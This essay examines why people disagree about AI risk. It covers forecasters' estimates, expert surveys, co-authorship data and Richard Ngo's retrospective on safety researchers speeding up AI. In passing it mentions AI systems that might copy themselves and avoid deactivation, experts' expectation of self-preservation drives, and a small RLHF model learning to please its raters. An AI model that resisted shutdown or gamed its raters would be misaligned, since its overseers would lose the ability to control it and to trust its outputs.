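|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
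| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates changed very little, and argument explains only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to "takeover". That participant may have been just as pessimistic as before, because the study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as catastrophe, not disempowerment.

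Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't seem to be the main cause either. After 80 hours, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments that group gave for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, though, and some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them.

This result isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most of those scholars had the advantage of being able to run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

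Evidence can sometimes weaken beliefs that seem to serve a psychological need. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* discusses experiments in which a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by answering their particular reasons with evidence. Many psychologists had thought such people believed because they wanted to. Failing to change someone's mind also doesn't show that they have a motive for their belief.

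### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning here questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift people's estimates for 2100. The institute collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates, or roughly one percentage point.

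If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the case where evaluators don't find these abilities by 2030, and the concerned group's median falls from 25% to about 23%.

The sceptics' small expected movement follows from the arithmetic and need not reflect stubbornness. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that she will soon put the risk at 1%, her estimate today should already be at least 0.2% (0.2 × 1%). A person who says 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried, however open-minded she is.

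Sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research. Participants often didn't know whether a result should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Growth that fast would mean that AI was extremely powerful, but also that people had kept enough control of it to use it productively.

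These conditional forecasts are shaky. One question was what people would think if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, this scenario was among the developments they expected to alarm them most. When they spent about an hour, the median participant expected to become less worried, presumably because such disasters might force governments to act. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

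Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that have little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The groups also broke the problem down in opposite ways. A sceptic might list five things that must all go wrong, give each a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and get 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned participant might list three things that must all go right, give each a 90% chance in the same way, and get a 27% chance that at least one fails. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and although the figures are invented, the results are close to the groups' actual medians.

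The disagreement was also partly about timing. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were close. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Some people on opposite sides of the study might well have supported the same safety rules.

All these estimates are from spring 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups' predictions were too late, but the experts' was closer. That is some reason to trust the experts more about AI's abilities, but much less reason to trust them more about whether a capable AI would want to harm anyone.

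### How each side judged the other

The clearest sign of distrust came from two questions about other people's opinions. The sceptics said they would learn more from superforecasters becoming worried than from anything else on the list. The concerned group's second most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said the answer would not change their view at all.

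Rosenberg and colleagues don't think participants were simply following their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But if you think their reasoning is bad, they might have changed their minds for another bad reason.

The participants mostly attributed their opponents' views to poor judgement. A sceptic with the alias Blake complained that the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity", inventing disasters from theory. When asked to give the other side's best arguments, Blake attributed to them a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Even so, seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and moderators stepped in only a few times, when exchanges became combative.

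The study is a poor guide to how people attribute motives in public. The institute chose participants partly for being collaborative, paid them by the hour and gave them moderators, none of which applies on X. Alexander's 2018 survey also suggests that the choice of participants matters, since his readers blamed moral failure less often than a more general online sample did.

Some concerned participants thought catastrophe was likely partly because companies and governments have strong incentives to press on before anyone solves alignment. One called the leading laboratories "reckless". Their forecast therefore relied partly on a conflict of interest between AI companies and everyone else. A sceptic could dispute that conflict with evidence about how companies behave. In such an exchange, the concerned participants would apply conflict theory to the companies and mistake theory to the sceptics.

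Some participants may have had a personal stake in their conclusions. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the study and suggested some of the concerned participants. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was tiny might have to find other work. It is harder to see what a superforecaster would lose by becoming worried, yet the superforecasters also hardly changed their views.

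### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The collaboration was between people worried about extinction and people who doubted it. It didn't examine the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, where the distraction argument matters most. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of that argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

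Each group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

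Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

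One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small difference in the other direction that could easily have been due to chance.

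The experiments therefore give good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could give both extinction and unemployment nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce this year has to choose. The premises Swoboda and colleagues drew from the distraction argument are about investment, executives and legislation, none of which these experiments measured. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly says the finding weighs against distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

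If the finding also held for institutions, part of the dispute would rest on a mistaken belief that the two sides were in conflict. AI ethics scholars would be defending a share of public concern that nobody was taking from them, and evidence could in principle persuade them to stop. If it held only for individuals, the conflict over budgets and agendas would remain.

When Hoes announced the paper, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", a dismissive phrase for existential risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post by someone who takes that risk seriously, called the wording "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the result, on the grounds that if Hoes was biased, it was against the side her finding helped. This is a sensible way to treat a researcher you distrust, but it works only when the result goes against the researcher's apparent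 sympathies.

### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the most direct defence of mistake theory. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risk. Experts in the other cluster saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

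The second group knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will want some of the same things, such as resources and continued existence. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

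His own results make this doubtful. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Concern could also lead people to learn the term, because someone who finds the danger plausible will read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study, so they were bound to know the terms. The concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work.

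In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts, including a warning from Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and five minutes of reading is no substitute for knowing the literature. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had far more time, and their opinions hardly changed either.

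Field's survey shows that the camps overlap. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Those experts are neither predicting doom nor dismissing the risks.

Some of Field's experts worked in industry, so his figures also allow a rough check on the role of self-interest. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, industry experts averaged 3.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. A conflict theorist would expect that order, because safety researchers have an interest in the risk being real and companies have the opposite interest. But the order could also arise because people who are already worried choose to become safety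 researchers. A commercial motive should be most visible in responses to the statement that safety work slows progress and wastes time, yet industry experts agreed with it least of the three groups, averaging 1.86, compared with 2.14 among safety researchers. The survey included fewer than twenty people from industry, and an engineer's opinion isn't company policy, but these answers give little support to a crude theory of self-interest.

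### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (early 2026), Roytburg and Miller looked at what researchers do instead of what they say. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all its keyword matches. They classed papers scoring 1 as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, by combining the author's papers.

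Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people in the same category. It was 83.1% overall, which they present as evidence of a schism, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both camps' figures are lower than the overall one, presumably because of how they treated authors with mixed records, but they don't explain the difference.

The author network consisted of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these, 51% had published on both safety and ethics, 27% only on safety and 22% only on ethics. This fits poorly with the idea of two separate camps, but the 51% figure overstates how many people really work on both subjects, because it includes someone with nine papers on bias and one that also matches a safety keyword.

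According to the abstract, 5% of papers also account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The figure in the results section is for authors, not papers, and shows that 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics pass through the best-connected 5%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would exist without any dispute between the camps.

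A better measure of separation is the share of researcher pairs, one from each camp, that are connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% if the camp labels were assigned at random, which is a real but moderate gap.

Experts' worries don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralised power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. AI ethics scholars have long warned about several of these top risks, and AI safety researchers about others.

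Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between AI safety and AI ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship data can't establish that, because people mostly write papers with colleagues who share their methods, laboratory or funding. Specialists in computer vision and in translation, for example, may rarely work together even if they don't dislike each other. To find out whether hostility keeps safety and ethics researchers apart, someone would have to ask them why they haven't collaborated, or compare them with two neighbouring fields that get on well.

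## Conflict theory inside the AI safety movement, 2025 and 2026

People who work on AI safety have also used the two theories to criticise one another. In April 2025 Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that much of the thinking about alignment is a mistake theory. They were speaking for themselves rather than the company. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

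1. Much work on alignment assumes that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on the same beliefs, values and plans. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence.
2. The axiom is optional, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replace Euclid's axiom get a different geometry, but a consistent one.
3. Many disagreements persist even when people have plenty of education, information and time.
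4. Societies hold together anyway, because courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise let people live alongside those they disagree with.
5. So AI developers should help people manage lasting disagreement instead of searching for a single set of values to put into a machine.

Their main example of the first step is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim for what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together. They object that the proposal treats people's present disagreements as noise.

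They want many specialised AI systems, with each community helping to set the rules for the ones it uses. A system that helps comedians can risk an offensive joke, but a single system that also had to provide technical support couldn't, so it would be bland. They also want to spread power among many institutions, so that no person, company or machine can dominate the rest.

The third step in their argument is the weakest. They argue that people learn their culture's rules without knowing which ones matter, so nobody can tell from within their own culture which of their values other cultures share. That is a good reason to doubt that agreement is close, but it doesn't show that evidence never produces it. They also say they reject the distinction between fact and opinion, yet they later separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.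 The disagreement over how likely AI is to kill everyone seems to be one that better information might resolve.

They call their view conflict theory, though without Alexander's emphasis on coercion. The label fits badly because Alexander ended up defining mistake theorists as people who look for ways around political conflicts, which describes anyone who relies on courts and compromise.

One reader expected AI to have more thinking power than all of humanity by 2035, and thought that teaching chatbots good manners missed the point. Leibo and colleagues replied that rudeness is only a current example, and that inappropriate behaviour will do more harm as people give AI more authority. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a machine that could overpower a court would obey its rulings. They recommend feedback mechanisms that get stronger when an AI tries to manipulate them, but they don't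 explain in their post how to build one.

### Does intelligence bring agreement?

The first commenter on the post denied that rationalists expect values to converge. The commenter wrote that a rational person can want anything, and that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would act only where human values turn out to be coherent. Leibo and colleagues answered that values aren't fixed in advance. Someone who grows up with rock music and rarely hears anything else comes to think "I like rock music" and then chooses accordingly. If culture shapes moral values in the same way, researchers who look for what all humans agree on may find only what their own culture takes for granted. This is a fair warning to anyone who tries to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal, though all humans may still agree on some values.

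Another commenter raised the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind with any level of intelligence can have any goal. Most people in AI safety accept it, so the commenter guessed that these people were really conflict theorists. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips wouldn't be making a mistake that someone could correct. Leibo and colleagues replied that they weren't sure the thesis "has to lead either way" and that they reject a strong version of it.

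The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether human values would converge, because it is about which minds are possible, not what humans would come to want. Humans share a biology and much of their history, so their values might converge even if a machine's never would. A person can therefore consistently be a conflict theorist about relations between humans and machines and a mistake theorist about relations among humans.

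One LessWrong commenter is undecided between conflict theory and mistake theory because the answer partly depends on metaethics, which asks whether there are moral truths and how anyone could know them. If everyone should ultimately hold the same values, today's conflicts are all mistakes, but nobody will find out soon whether that is so. The commenter mostly works on correcting mistakes, partly because they have no talent for political fights, and tries not to obstruct allies who do fight. They also suggest that people this unsure of their values shouldn't seize power at everyone else's risk, and that a wise AI adviser might convince them not to. But uncertainty about what to want can also be a reason to seek power, since power helps keep one's options open.

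### Ngo's retrospective

Ngo, who had defended conflict theory in 2018, later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In August 2026 he published *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment researchers helped speed up AI. He argued that fear of criticising powerful people and "strong charitability/mistake theory norms" had kept the community from working out who was fooling themselves and who was lying. He said the community had given Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years.

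Ngo's evidence comes from three companies. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use. Several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague justifying the project by saying that models would be more honest if they could look things up. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, and its success brought many billions of dollars into the field.

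DeepMind made no serious push towards large language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from OpenAI, joined and started one. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as tackling alignment "directly". Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, so Anthropic was building the thing it proposed to align.

This is good evidence that safety researchers accelerated AI, but weaker evidence that charitable norms were to blame. Ngo's best evidence for that is his own reaction to Altman. Altman had argued that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that could make a later breakthrough dangerously sudden. Ngo took this seriously until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. He now thinks he was "flinching away"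 from the possibility that Altman wasn't sincere.

Elsewhere he says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He found that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and was horrified at how sycophantic he had been. He also says he deserves little credit for leaving, since he left mainly because OpenAI dissolved his team.

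Some former colleagues added their own recollections. One person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 wrote that the company steered researchers towards dismissing questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal advocacy. The resistance came mainly from the middle of the organisation, where people cared about its reputation and didn't know enough to see that AGI might be near. Both interest and error were involved, and persuasion eventually worked. Someone from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously poor. The norms evidently didn't stop people from objecting in private, though Ngo mostly complains about what they failed to say in public.

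### Rationalisation or honest disagreement?

Ngo mainly argues that people who bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, was the kind of reader Ngo wanted to persuade. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. He argued that current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they produce text that roughly describes their reasoning, which people can monitor. He asked Ngo to weigh such benefits against the harm of accelerating AI.

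Ngo replied that nobody can evaluate those counterfactuals reliably. He asked Marks to imagine people who see the First World War coming and try to prevent it, but end up designing weapons that spare more civilians. Each improvement might be defensible, but together they could attract investment in the war. Marks accepted much of the comparison, though he didn't think it applied to people who do safety research for every company to use.

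Another commenter thought motivated reasoning explained less than Ngo supposed, because someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research will see less harm in making them more capable. This commenter also estimated that safety researchers had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by two to four years at most. Ngo's own account of the history gives some support to an explanation based on error. He believes that MIRI, which had no commercial AI product, also once tried to build AGI. If that was a mistake, commercial interest can't explain every such mistake.

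Jan Kulveit accepted most of the diagnosis but emphasised incentives. In early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thoughts. The group published nothing about these ideas and worked on other subjects. For the next few years it had trouble keeping people and raising money. People get little credit for declining to make an advance. Even Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, gained attention partly because he had worked at OpenAI before he spoke out against it.

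In Kulveit's account, people come to believe that their rewarding job is harmless or even helpful, and rarely decide to endanger everyone for money. Alexander wondered in 2018 whether such sincere bias was just another mistake. The practical difference is that correcting an ordinary mistake can be enough to change someone's mind, whereas someone whose job rewards a belief may soon find another argument for it.

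A commenter called Lukas pressed Ngo on how he could tell. Many of the people Ngo criticises admit that speeding up AI is bad, but think other benefits outweigh the harm. To show that they reasoned badly, Ngo would have to weigh the harms against the benefits, or show that their arguments were too weak or inconsistent to be sincere. Ngo took the second approach, proposing that the community treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. Lukas thought this would rule out too many good plans. Any plan to reduce a risk, including Ngo's plan to criticise AI companies more openly, seems to require some guess about what would happen without it.

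One reader noticed "a kind of Motte-and-Bailey effect" in the post, with the motte being that researchers don't realise how power has influenced them, and the bailey that most safety work is useless and they should stop supporting the companies. Ngo's exchange with Lukas partly supports this reading. When Lukas asked about the size of the harm, Ngo said his main contention was about rationalisation. He later told the community to find an alternative strategy "or else to go sit on a beach somewhere", which is hard to justify without some view of the harm. But he had opened the post with the modest claim as his most important point, and he wants people to accept it, so it isn't a motte in Shackel's sense. A fairer criticism is that his advice goes further than that claim can support.

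### Who profits from the warnings?

Critics outside the movement make harsher accusations. In January 2025, Ben Landau-Taylor wrote in Palladium that "AI doomers" had inspired the companies they feared. He says that in 2013 he asked two rationalist leaders whether their campaign might cause an arms race, and both found it plausible. He also describes close ties between funders and companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario later left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

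These ties are good reasons to ask who checked whom. Landau-Taylor goes further and suggests that slowing AI down makes sense if advocates of a slowdown need more time to take power themselves. He argues that governments are becoming less competent, so delay wouldn't otherwise help. But someone could want delay simply because alignment research takes time. He may think such research is hopeless, but other people can sincerely disagree.

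The investor Marc Andreessen had made a more general accusation in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He divided supporters of AI regulation into Baptists and bootleggers, terms taken from Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported Prohibition because they opposed alcohol on principle, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen's bootleggers include people who earn a living by spreading alarm and executives who want rules that protect them from competition.

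In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry makes regulation serve its own interests instead of the public's. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. The reply is relevant because a law that exempts small companies is a poor way to keep them out of the market, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has no commercial interest in other rules.

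Both sides have also paid for political campaigns. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Alexander's free-rider argument doesn't apply to donors this large, since they can hope to change the outcome themselves. Their spending is evidence that they care about the rules, but not evidence about which rules would be best for everyone else.

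Some people blame the AI safety movement for starting the conflict with the AI industry. Levine replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that this treats the absence of regulation as the default and any attempt at oversight as the first attack. He is right that a company can have an interest in avoiding regulation before anyone campaigns for it. As he accepts, this doesn't settle whether the campaigners chose good tactics.

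The suspicion has also spread to people within the movement. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accused a sizeable part of the movement of making excuses for large AI companies because its members benefit financially or have made themselves into people those companies would hire. The commenter pointed out that effective altruists don't found synthetic virology companies to contain germs better than the competition. The comparison is a good one, but Anthropic's defenders could answer that powerful AI will arrive whatever the company does, and fewer people believe that about new viruses.

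Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, wrote that some people had warned ControlAI, which campaigns for binding regulation, of the "downside risks" of its approach and told it to concentrate on current issues. He thought this advice too cautious. ControlAI went ahead, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign. Alfour's method was to get people's attention and then inform them. He rejected caution towards politicians but still tried to persuade them, much as a mistake theorist would. The lawmakers' support shows that open talk of extinction needn't put them off, though supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a burdensome law.

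### What a motive can show

Motives matter most when someone asks to be believed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system is safe. An independent tester calls 90% of safe systems safe, but also 10% of dangerous ones. If this tester says the system is safe, the chance that it is safe rises to 90%. A tester who depends on the developer's money might call 99% of safe systems safe, but also 80% of dangerous ones. If this tester says the system is safe, the chance rises only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%.

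The dependent tester's bad news is stronger evidence. If that tester says the system is dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. Ngo's admissions about himself carry some weight for the same reason. It is less clear when a company is speaking against its interests. Amodei's supporters see a warning from Anthropic as an admission against the company's interests, but Sacks sees it as part of a commercial strategy.

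Actions that require a sacrifice can help decide between such readings, provided someone can confirm them. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. If Anthropic held Claude back out of caution, it gave up a chance to be first in a huge market. One of Ngo's readers pointed to an interview in which Amodei gave caution as the reason, but wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake.

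None of this matters much when people can check an argument for themselves. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without RLHF. Ngo calls this suspect, because in an earlier OpenAI study people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times its size. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Ngo eventually agreed that this could shrink the effect considerably, but he still thinks it looks bad that Christiano didn't discuss the study. That omission may be a reason to trust Christiano less, but what the study shows about RLHF depends on how the raters affected the result, not on his motives.

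Researchers can test part of Ngo's larger claim in the same way. One commenter had helped to study whether supposed safety tests measure something else. In about half of the tests the team examined, scores correlated closely with models' general abilities, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. This is a reason to distrust those tests even if all their designers were sincere.

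### Trusting an adversary, rejecting an ally

If Ngo is right about Altman, the alignment community mistakenly trusted an adversary. In that case, it lent its reputation and some of its best researchers to a company that was working against its goals, and it noticed too late to have much influence. Ngo also complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI. Coxon resigned the following month with a similar complaint.

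In the same post, Ngo made at least a small version of the opposite error, treating an ally as an enemy. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo, who had inferred Amodei's position from his role as the team's leader and senior author, withdrew the criticism.

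The greater harm is losing people who might help. One commenter argued that AI companies need employees who fear the technology, and that telling them all to quit would leave its development to people who don't fear it. Suspicion can also be hard to limit. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that alignment will become more central to "the coming power struggles over AI". He regrets accepting an offer from Resolution, an alignment research organisation, partly because he thinks it gave in to vague concerns about potential hires. He acknowledges that someone involved would probably describe this as trying to create a comfortable place to work.

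How suspicious to be depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose trusting an adversary costs 10 and rejecting an ally costs 2. If *q* is the chance that the other person is an adversary, rejecting them is better than trusting them when

10*q* > 2(1 − *q*), so when *q* > 1/6, or about 17%.

A community facing these losses should reject many people who are probably honest. But if it can reliably check what someone is doing at a loss of 1, checking is better than trusting when *q* is above 10% and better than rejecting when *q* is below 50%. Most doubtful cases fall in that range.

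Ngo suggests that people who make important decisions should say publicly which beliefs those decisions depend on, and then either admit when events prove them wrong or announce that their reasons have changed. He argues that if Amodei had publicly committed Anthropic to staying behind the frontier, its employees and the wider community could have responded when it moved ahead. Making such statements would do little harm to honest leaders and would make it harder for dishonest ones to change course unnoticed.
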